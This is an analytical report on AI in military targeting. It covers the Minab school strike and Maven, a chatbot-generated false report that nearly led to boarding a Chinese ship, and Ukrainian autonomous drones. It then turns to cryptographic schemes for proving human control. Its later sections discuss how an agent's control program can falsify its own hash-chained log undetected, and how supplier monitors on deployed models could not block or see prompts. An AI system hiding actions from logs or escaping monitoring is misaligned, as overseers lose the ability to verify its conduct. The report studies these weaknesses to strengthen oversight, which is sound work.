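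The death toll in Minab is still uncertain. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, while CNN says the same media counted 168 children and 14 adults. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives two lower counts: 156 from the local prosecutor and 157 from independent investigators, 123 of them children. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran attributes at least 178 civilian deaths to two strikes. Of these deaths, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which leaves about 156 for Minab, in line with Shalev's two figures.

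The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images analyzed by the Washington Post show that the building gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A play area has been visible on Google Earth since 2017. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* also describes a painted sports field, blue and pink walls, and the removal of nearby watchtowers. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the target to Central Command, which ran the war.

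The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which recounts a Los Angeles Times investigation published in August, reports that one analyst had noticed the change. The analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

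Commanders may have had another warning besides the note that never reached them. In early July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date and needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". The sources said that ignoring them contributed directly to the strike.

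These alerts considerably strengthen the legal case against the strike. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Old intelligence alone would not prove that, since a commander may have no practical way to learn that a file is wrong. A commander who overrides a warning has much less of an excuse, particularly when the attacker chose the date of the attack. One could object that if nearly every file carried the same alert, it gave no reason to look at this one first. CNN's account does not give the share of targets with alerts.

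The US government initially blamed Iran. President Trump did so on March 7 without offering evidence, according to ProPublica. The next day the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. On March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes him saying the investigation was "coming to an end".

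The independent investigation's findings were still unpublished in early December. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that a general from outside Central Command had submitted them in April and that Central Command had held them since. Two quick damage assessments were finished within a week, but nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources suspected damage control, because a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the president a year earlier, and the DIA's director later lost his job. A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that it was delayed by the work of tracing failures that went back years.

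That explanation is plausible, since the label was years old. But it does not explain why, according to the same sources, only a handful of officers could read the interviews while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Even a confidential warning about the fault seems to have stayed within a small group.

In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. That conclusion fits the leaked accounts of a mislabeled target. But the mission lacked the American records that would show who knew what, and Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the State Department noted that the administration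 had left the Human Rights Council, which created the mission.

### What did Maven do?

Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the bombing campaign initially blamed the Minab strike on human and data failures, not AI, according to Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the compound was a fixed target, of the kind that analysts put on lists years in advance, and that people should have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti adds that software that compared old and new images, or even an internet search, might have caught the mistake.

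Maven was nonetheless central to the campaign. It identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck at 13,000 after a month. A little over 1,000 were struck on the first day, which implies an average of about 400 a day afterwards. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

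In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike on an Iranian school, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarizes the investigation, though its headline claims more than its text. The text describes Central Command staff who had minutes for work that used to take hours. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

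Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. This and the officials' account can both be true, because a program can work as designed while its users wrongly assume that it performs a check nobody built. This differs from the usual automation bias because the staff were taking the absence of a warning as reassurance more than they were accepting a wrong output. The absence of a warning is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings existed and commanders bypassed them. Perhaps the alerts appeared in a different program from the one these staff used, or only to more senior people.

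The public still does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only displayed an entry from the old list. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude is the Anthropic model inside Maven, and the company and the Pentagon were disputing its permitted uses. Albergotti describes a narrower role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents, and says AI was used mostly for unknown or moving targets. Nobody has published the list that would show which description fits Minab. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

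Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners also use more public information and update their targets before anyone authorizes a strike. Officials say people still make every decision to strike.

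These changes address a weakness, since public images would have revealed the playground. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so the same wrong entry could return in the next plan. A new warning will help only if someone has to respond to it. If CNN's sources are right, commanders in February went ahead despite warnings. A rule blocking a strike until a named officer answered the alert in writing would have slowed them down and left evidence of who accepted the risk.

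Judged by the five claims set out earlier, the missile apparently stayed within its bounds and hit the target its planners chose. The approving officer seems to have lacked the relevant information, but it is still unknown whether that officer saw an alert. The target's history in Maven and the official database would show this if it includes the age of each image, the alerts, who dismissed them, and what the final reviewer opened. The investigators have presumably seen much of that history.

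### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, produced using AI, that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The law of naval warfare lets a state at war stop and search a neutral merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a forbidden cargo, so the legality of the boarding would have depended on the report. Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems, barely applies to a chatbot used to write intelligence reports. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI do apply, including the principle that AI should be traceable.

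*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

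The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who receives a chatbot's answer may well ask where the information came from, but an officer who receives a report in the usual format may assume that an analyst has already asked. Everyone further along the chain could then use their judgment in good faith, with nothing in the report to show that it came from a chatbot.

CNN relied on four anonymous people, two of whom described the preparations to board. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was headed. The sources may be right that the report was false, but outsiders cannot check this. Whether a boarding would have led to war is speculation.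 Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP.

Human review stopped this operation, and defenders of the approval step can reasonably count it as a success. It is less clear whether a procedure required officials to look again or someone happened to be suspicious. CNN found no single military standard for verifying AI-generated information. Comparing the chatbot's saved conversation with the manifest, the intercepts and the finished report would show where the error entered. Investigators would need the original conversation because the same chatbot may give a different answer the next time.

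### Ukraine: the last few hundred meters

In Ukraine the typical AI weapon is a small attack drone with added terminal guidance. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video feed and locks the software onto it, and the drone steers itself through the last few hundred meters even if jamming or a hill cuts the link. Under the definitions in the American directive, this drone would normally count as a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive does not bind Ukraine, but Additional Protocol I does, and it requires states to review new weapons and verify targets. Ukraine has also endorsed the Political Declaration.

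The most detailed public figures are from 2024 and 2025 and probably understate current use. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or 0.5% of a total of roughly two million. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would supply another 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That is a large increase, but the kits would still equip only a small part of a fleet of millions.

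Bondar put the success rate at 10% to 20% for manually flown drones and around 70% to 80% for self-guiding ones. The manual range roughly fits an estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defense institute, that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their target. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, a unit would need an average of between six and seven manual drones for each success, but only one or two self-guiding ones. Self-guiding drones were so few in 2024, however, that they would have accounted for only about 2.5% of all successes.

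The higher figure needs more caution because developers and units that want more equipment benefit from good results, and pilots may save the better drones for easier targets. More importantly for human control, a success rate does not show whether the drone hit the object its pilot chose.

Finding targets automatically is harder than following one that a pilot has marked. In March 2026 Air Force Times quoted a Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk, who said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. In those figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figures may be outdated because computer vision changes quickly, and Maven's present accuracy is not public.

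Ukrainian officials have been fairly open that some drones finish attacks without an operator. After its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, the Security Service of Ukraine said that drones which lost their signal had used AI to continue along a planned route and had detonated at designated targets. This is an official admission of use, but the service was celebrating its own operation and gave no error rate. That month, Ukrainian military intelligence described the parts of a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. As in the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya, such parts do not show whether the drone chose its own target on a particular flight.

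Better evidence may already exist in Ukraine, which awards units points for hits they can prove on video and lets them exchange the points for more drones. An inspector could compare the image the pilot locked onto with a second drone's footage of the impact, and count how often the two showed the same object. But units have little reason to submit footage of their misses, and none to submit footage of a strike on the wrong car, so the inspector would need the footage from every launch, including those that earned no points.

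### How did each fact come out?

| Fact | How it became public | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's error rate and 20-second reviews | Six anonymous officers, through journalists | Israel denies using AI to identify militants |
| Gospel recommends targets | The Israeli army's own website | Acknowledged |
| A US missile hit the Minab school | Video and wreckage, then a leaked preliminary inquiry | Cooper said the incident "correlated" with a US attack; no formal acceptance of blame |
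| The school was the intended point of impact | UN inquiry | Rejected by the United States |
| Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence | Anonymous sources, through CNN | "The investigation is ongoing" |
| An analyst noted the school in 2019 | Los Angeles Times investigation | The DIA did not directly address the flaws |
| A chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo | Four anonymous sources, through CNN | No response |
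| Ukrainian drones complete attacks without a link | Ukraine's security service | Acknowledged |

Armed forces volunteered information about capabilities they were proud of. Almost everything known about hurried reviews and ignored warnings came from people who spoke anonymously, usually to journalists. Official inquiries contributed less than their powers would suggest. The American inquiry had access to the evidence but published nothing. The UN inquiry did publish its findings, but it had to reach them without that access.

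Outsiders also learned about the physical event much sooner than about the human decision behind it. It took eight days to authenticate a video of the missile at Minab and eleven for the preliminary finding to leak. The bypassed alerts became public after more than four months, and the changes to Maven after nearly seven. By then the United States had struck thousands more targets.

Leaks also give a skewed sample. An officer has a strong reason to call a reporter about a dead schoolchild or a near-collision with China, but probably not about an empty warehouse bombed by mistake. Nobody leaks the thousands of approvals in which the reviewer looked carefully and was right. The known cases show that particular failures can happen, but they can't be used to calculate how often.

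## Can records of attacks prove human control?

Most of what leaked about these wars was probably also in the attackers' own files. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed that armed forces keep such files secret during a war but deposit a short code for each one with an international body. The code would reveal nothing about the file but would expose any later change to it. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, updated it in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), published on the national security site Lawfare.

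The plan assumes a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. The same vehicle can work either way, and Gubrud and Altmann expected that converting one might take only a software switch. Inspecting the software would not help much. Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive, and Altmann points out that the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. He and Gubrud therefore try to establish, after an attack, that a person selected the target and ordered the strike, rather than prove what the weapon can do. Merely supervising the weapon would not satisfy their rule, except in some last-second defenses against incoming missiles and shells.

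### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With one common method, SHA-256, the code has 64 characters whether the file is a sentence or an hour of video. Changing a single pixel of the video produces a completely different code. It is practically impossible to work back from the code to the video, or to make a second video with the same code. The code hides a file's contents only if they are hard to guess. If the file contained only the word "yes" or "no", anyone could compute the codes for both words and see which one matched.

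A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key, which is a secret number, and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't identify that person.

To create a trusted timestamp, an outside service adds the current time to a hash of the file and signs the two together. This proves that the file existed by then, but not when the events in it took place. An army could obtain a timestamp today for a video it staged last week.

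Gubrud and Altmann rely on hashes and recorded times. Their published descriptions do not mention digital signatures, but adding them would let an inspector confirm which device produced a code.

### One attack, from the order to the inspection

Suppose an operator at a distant base controls an armed drone, which fires a missile at a truck and flies home. Before the mission, she and her commander each use a physical key that holds a personal identity code. The drone will not operate without both keys, and the operator and commander are each responsible for keeping their own key safe.

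The operator selects the truck at 14:03:05 and orders the attack at 14:03:20. The control station saves the video and other data on her screen, the commands she gives, and the two identity codes. A camera also films her hands on the controls and her view of the console. The record runs from just before she selects the truck until shortly after she orders the attack. Her armed forces keep it in what Altmann calls a "black box".

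A separate device computes the hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. They call the hash and the time together a "use of force identifier". The station sends the identifier over the radio link to another glass box on the drone.

The drone's glass box detects the missile launch through its own sensor or a signal from the weapon. It stores the time, 14:03:21, and a hash of the drone's data. If it had recorded the launch at 14:03:18, the launch would have come before the operator's order, so the order could not have caused it. This comparison works only if the clocks that timed the order and the launch agree closely. The identifier in the drone's box shows that this drone was in contact with this console just after the attack, when the station sent the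 identifier, but does not strictly prove contact during the attack.

Some weeks later, inspectors from the treaty body visit the base. They check that the glass boxes are properly installed and working, and copy the codes. In the 2024 version, they can also download codes more often from a national server. Seven months after the attack, the inspectors ask for the record of 14:03:20. The operator's government hands it over, and they compute its hash, which matches the code they already hold. They then know that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, and they can watch what the operator saw and did.

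| Stage | What the armed forces hold | What the treaty body holds | What the treaty body can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the attack | Both full records | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| After copying the codes | Both full records | Hashes and times | How many attacks there were, and when |
| After requesting the record | Both full records | The record of this attack | What the operator saw and did, and when |

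The other attacks stay secret. Altmann argues that even a thief who stole the whole database of codes would learn nothing useful. That is true of the codes themselves, but the attack times would probably be useful. A list of 400 attack times from one base would show how its activity rose and fell, and an enemy could match some of them to explosions it had seen. Copying the codes only every few weeks would reduce the danger.

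Gubrud and Altmann also want a state to be able to reveal selected details of a record and withhold the rest. A single hash of the whole record would not allow this, because inspectors would need the complete file to recompute the code. A standard solution is to hash each part separately (the film of the operator's hands, the sensor video, the map) and then hash the list of those codes. The state could then show the film and withhold the map, and inspectors could still check that the film was part of the original record.

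### How many records should inspectors open?

Altmann suggests that the treaty body could select attacks at random or in response to suspicions. Random selection works quite well when violations are not too rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded attacks broke the rule and inspectors open 100 records. The chance that all ten violations are among the 900 unopened records is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × ... × (891/991) ≈ 0.35,

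so the inspectors will find at least one with a probability of about 65%. Opening 260 records raises this to about 95%. If each record takes four hours to study, 260 records would keep 26 inspectors busy for a 40-hour week.

Inspectors would not need a much larger sample for a larger war. If 100 of 10,000 attacks broke the rule, the same 1% rate, checking about 300 records would give them a 95% chance of finding a violation. But sampling is a poor way to find one serious case. If only one of 1,000 attacks broke the rule, inspectors who checked 260 records would have a 26% chance of finding it, and they would have to check 950 to reach 95%.

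These figures also assume that inspectors recognize every violation they see. If they recognize only half, opening 260 records gives them about a 75% chance of detecting at least one of the ten. A government could also claim to have lost 3% of its records and hide all ten violations among those 30 files. The deposited codes would at least prove that the missing files had once existed, and a sample of 260 would include about eight of them. The treaty would need to set how many records a state may lose before the losses themselves count as a breach.

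Suspicious signs are a better guide for rare cases. Altmann's examples include a reaction that seems too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Witnesses and online material might provide other signs.

### Attacks missing from the list

Opening all 1,000 records would not reveal the ten illegal attacks if they were never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails. An agent that did only what is in its log could have the same signed and hashed log as one that also did something forbidden and left it out. Every signature and hash is valid in both cases, so no method that reads only this log can tell them apart. To confirm that every action followed the rules, a checker also needs a record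 that comes from someone the audited party does not control and would reveal any forbidden action. Refuting the claim is easier because one proven exception is enough.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on working software. They made a coding agent's control program falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out the AI model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the others. The program's hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, was still valid in all 28 runs. In a separate test, panels of three people who read logs with no other evidence noticed 37% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones.

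The team then kept a second log outside the control program, at a point its messages to the model had to pass through. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. With so few genuine records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The second log also revealed an accidental fault in one widely used program, which had dropped some of the model's replies from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

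In the weapons scheme, the glass box on the drone plays part of this role, since a launch it detects without a matching order from the console would stand out. The scheme also requires states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but an unregistered drone has no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann replied in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a state could hardly hide. That reply is weaker now, at least for small drones. Kallenborn observes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home.

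Ammunition accounts could fill some of the gap. If a base received 40 missiles and has 12 left, inspectors should find 28 recorded launches or an explanation. The same armed forces would usually keep these accounts, so the accounts would be less independent than the outside log in Dai's experiment. But a cheating unit would have to falsify two sets of records kept by different people.

### A genuine record of a bad decision

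A matching hash proves that the record is unchanged, but the information the operator saw may have been false from the start. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small civilian drones, warns that invalid sensor data can lead a flight controller to take unsafe actions. If an enemy had faked the drone's position, the record would contain the false position and good evidence that the operator had acted on it honestly.

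A government that fakes the console video itself is harder to deal with. It could play an old video on the console, film an operator selecting a truck in it, and let the drone choose its own target. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the console's video with the data the drone stored during the attack. They would need the full records from both, and a government that controlled the software on the console and the drone might be able to falsify them.

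An operator may also press the button without thinking. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim only for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. To reduce the problem, they would regulate the console so that, when the system marks several possible targets, the operator must take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. They also object that the American directive does not make clear what selecting a target involves. An operator might have to move a cursor over the target, or only say "go".

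Their standard for commanders is much stricter than current practice. The commander must have enough information to tell fighters from civilians and weigh the expected harm "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and must otherwise hold fire. An officer who knew of a truck only from its label on a Maven map would fail this test. The film could help show such a failure, for instance if the operator never had unprocessed video on her screen. But like the approval logs, it could not show that she had thought about the video, and Zhao acknowledges the same limit for records of office software. The planted errors and second reviews described earlier would still be needed.

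An operator might leave her key in the console for the next person, and the record would then name the wrong operator. The film might reveal this if it showed more than the operator's hands. A stolen signing key is more dangerous because the thief could produce new records that looked genuine, although he could not replace an old record whose code the treaty body already held. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) explains that someone who controls an entire hash chain can rebuild it from the beginning, and that only a code stored elsewhere will expose the replacement. A record is therefore least secure between the attack and the time its code leaves the country, which is a good reason for daily downloads, despite what the times might reveal.

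It also matters who makes and controls the boxes. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares secure records with an aircraft's flight recorder. People trust the recorder because the airline doesn't build it, seal it or control who opens it. The glass box comes close to that standard because its design is open and inspectors check it. The black box with the full record does not, because the armed forces keep it and decide when to hand it over.

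### Drones that do not come back

The drone in the example returned with its glass box, but a one-way attack drone destroys itself. Altmann therefore proposes that it send its data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes. This preserves the evidence, but there is no longer an independent record on board, and everything the inspectors receive comes from a single station. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

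Jamming makes human control even harder to prove, because sealing the station's records would not fill the ninety-second gap in the earlier example. *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on a disconnected vehicle returning its records when it reconnects, but demonstrates this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone, which can be expected to return when an attack drone might not.

Drones that did not return were a special case in 2013, but in Ukraine they have become normal. Altmann expects his scheme to add negligible cost compared with developing and maintaining the weapons, which is surely right for large reusable aircraft. The burden would be much greater for cheap drones, because units use them up by the thousand and inspectors would have to register each one and inspect consoles near the front. Inspectors might have to settle for registering only consoles and batches of drones.

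Armed forces would also worry that the records could reveal their sensors and tactics, since an enemy might recover them from a captured drone or obtain a file that the treaty body had failed to protect. To reduce this risk, the scheme keeps the full records in national hands, and the treaty body requests only some of them, once they no longer matter to the fighting. Altmann thinks the delay could be months, but probably not much longer than a year. In a war that lasts for years, a record may still be sensitive after twelve months. A state could encrypt the data on the drone so that only its own staff could read it, but this would also hinder independent investigators who found the wreckage.

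### Evidence from the wreckage

Kallenborn proposes that investigators start from that wreckage and infer whether a weapon acted by itself, without needing the attacker's cooperation. Sensors might show that it reacted faster than any person could. A swarm of hundreds that adapts to events probably does not have an operator for each drone, although drones following a programmed GPS route can look similar. Recovered drones may contain flight logs, images and video. If a drone has no means of receiving remote commands, Kallenborn regards that as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. Finding an AI chip proves little, because the chip may only steady the final approach to a target that a person chose. If there is no chip, that is strong evidence against autonomy.

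A case from July 2026 shows how much wreckage can reveal about an attack. On July 6 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relies on a New York Times report that drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code on the computer was unencrypted and still readable. An opinion article, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), adds that the drone could operate without parts for remote piloting. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the area, and the AI reportedly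 selected the object to attack.

This evidence is considerably better than the evidence on the Kargu-2 in Libya, where the dispute is about how a drone that can work with or without an operator was used. The drone the investigators examined had no remote-piloting parts, so an operator could not have chosen the target during the flight. Someone could still have programmed the exact location beforehand, so the conclusion that the AI chose the target depends largely on the recognition software. The investigators also belong to one side in the war, but if they published the code, outside experts could check their reading of it. They were able to read the software on this drone, but Russia can encrypt it on the next ones.

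Ukraine has used such weapons too. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and added, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Altmann wrote in April 2024 that weapons able to search a region for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models, and that a preventive ban was therefore still possible. A ban would now require states to give up a weapon that some of them have already used.

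The two proposals would work better together. Wreckage can reveal an unregistered weapon that never had a glass box, and it gives the treaty body a reason to demand particular records. But wreckage is little help when the drone had a working radio, because only the operator's side can show that she used it. A sealed record would let her government disprove a false accusation, which Altmann considers one of the main incentives to take part.

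No one seems to have publicly tested the complete scheme on a real weapon. In 2024 Altmann called for simulations of the glass boxes and a systematic study of cheating, followed by hardware tests with governments. The experiments by Dai and colleagues support his idea of a second recorder, but they used software agents that did not have to survive jamming or an explosion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests devices that would enforce a rule as well as report on it. Such a device could block a launch until it received an operator's order. This would prevent some violations, but few commanders would welcome a device that might stop their weapons working when a link failed.

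Altmann believes that his method can check compliance with "an adequate degree of certainty". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is much less optimistic, rating the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. The assessments differ partly because Harack and colleagues consider detailed rules on how mobile weapons behave and deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, while Altmann checks one fact about each attack and assumes that governments want to prove it. His confidence seems reasonable for large, reusable drones whose owners cooperate. For cheap one-way drones under heavy jamming, Harack and colleagues' rating is more accurate.

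### Records for targeting software

The scheme covers uncrewed weapons, so it would miss most attacks in which AI only helped to choose the target. Suppose targeting software proposes a truck, an analyst shifts its marked position by 40 meters, a lawyer asks for a smaller bomb, a commander approves, and the pilot of an ordinary aircraft drops the bomb. A film of the pilot's hands would prove that a person released it, but would not show the earlier decisions that need checking, which were made on other people's screens.

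*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that staff should be able to see which model, version, data and rules shaped each output, and to reject the output without disrupting their work. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a general design for AI agents, treats the human decision as evidence. Its record would include who decided and with what authority, what information they saw, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) calls for a shorter record of the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome, which leaves out what the approver saw.

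For targeting software, these requirements would add up to a record like this:

| What to store | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|
| The data the software used, with dates and a copy or hash of each item | Whether old or false data led to the proposal |
| The model's version and settings | Whether anyone had tested and reviewed that version |
| The original recommendation, with its score and any warnings | What the software proposed before people changed it |
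| What each reviewer's screen showed and which files they opened | Whether they could have noticed the problem |
| Every edit, with its author and time | Who moved a target or dismissed a warning |
| The approval, with the exact target, weapon and period it covered | Whether the strike matched what the commander approved |

The record needs copies of database entries, not just links, because the entries can change. If the Defense Intelligence Agency corrected its entry for the school in Minab tomorrow, an inspector who followed a link to it would see the corrected version, not the one the planners used. The software also has to save its recommendation word for word, for the same reason that investigators would need the chatbot's original conversation in the case of the Chinese ship. In that case, the chain of edits would have shown every reader of the finished report that its main claim came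 from a chatbot.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that ties each system's legal review to a particular state of its model, so that the next check would detect any change made after the review. This would help with targeting software that is updated often. It would also improve Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, because their list of items to record omits the version of the drone's software.

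The last row of the table guards against a problem that Zhao illustrates with an invented example. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log records a confirmation click, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. Zhao counts this as a violation of the firm's policy, provided that the server's log is complete. In targeting, an approval would likewise have to name the coordinates, the weapon and the period, and become invalid if anyone changed them. Zhao also accepts approvals for a defined batch, partly because confirming every action separately may encourage people to click without thinking. An inspector could check a single approval for 50 buildings as easily as an approval for one, but it would be weak evidence that the commander had considered each building.

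Inspectors would need the refused proposals as well as the approved ones. These records would be large, and far more sensitive than a drone's video because they could expose an informant or an intercepted telephone. Delaying their release by a year would not make an informant safe. Governments are therefore unlikely to give the records to an international body, even in part. Instead, governments might deposit hashes of the records abroad and open the files only to their own security-cleared inspectors.

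A second party would also need to keep records. A targeting program has no missile launch for a glass box to detect, but its requests to the AI model have to pass through a server, much as the messages did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Whoever runs that server, in some cases a private company, could keep an independent log of those requests and the model's responses.

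## Can a supplier check how armed forces use its model?

A company can log every request to its AI model only while the model runs on servers the company controls. Armed forces do their most sensitive work on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. They also often use a model through a contractor's product, as US officers used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven. The model's maker may then know less about its use than the contractor does.

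### What a supplier can see

A supplier's contract usually includes a usage policy, which lists what the customer agrees not to do with the model. Developers can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Some suppliers insist on running the model on their own servers, or send staff with security clearances to work beside the users.

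| Safeguard | What the supplier sees when it runs the model | What is left on a classified network or in another company's product |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and usage policy | Nothing directly, but it can compare its logs with the terms | A written promise, sometimes from the contractor and not the armed forces |
| Trained refusals | Which requests the model refused | The model still refuses, but the supplier does not find out |
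| Filters | Suspicious requests, which it can block | The customer may hold the results and decide what to block |
| Its own servers | Requests, answers, times and volumes | Nothing, unless it also runs the servers inside the classified network |
| Cleared staff | How people work with the answers | Only what the customer shows them, and secrecy rules limit what they can report back |
| Logs | The full history of requests | The customer or contractor keeps them |

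The best public evidence comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, had a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts, but the monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To make changes, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test before anyone used it. Judge Rita Lin therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

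Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's own head of public sector business. The government had accused the company of keeping a back door into its models, so Anthropic had a reason to stress how little access it had. But the government did not rebut the evidence, and the same evidence weakens any claim that Anthropic could enforce its own limits.

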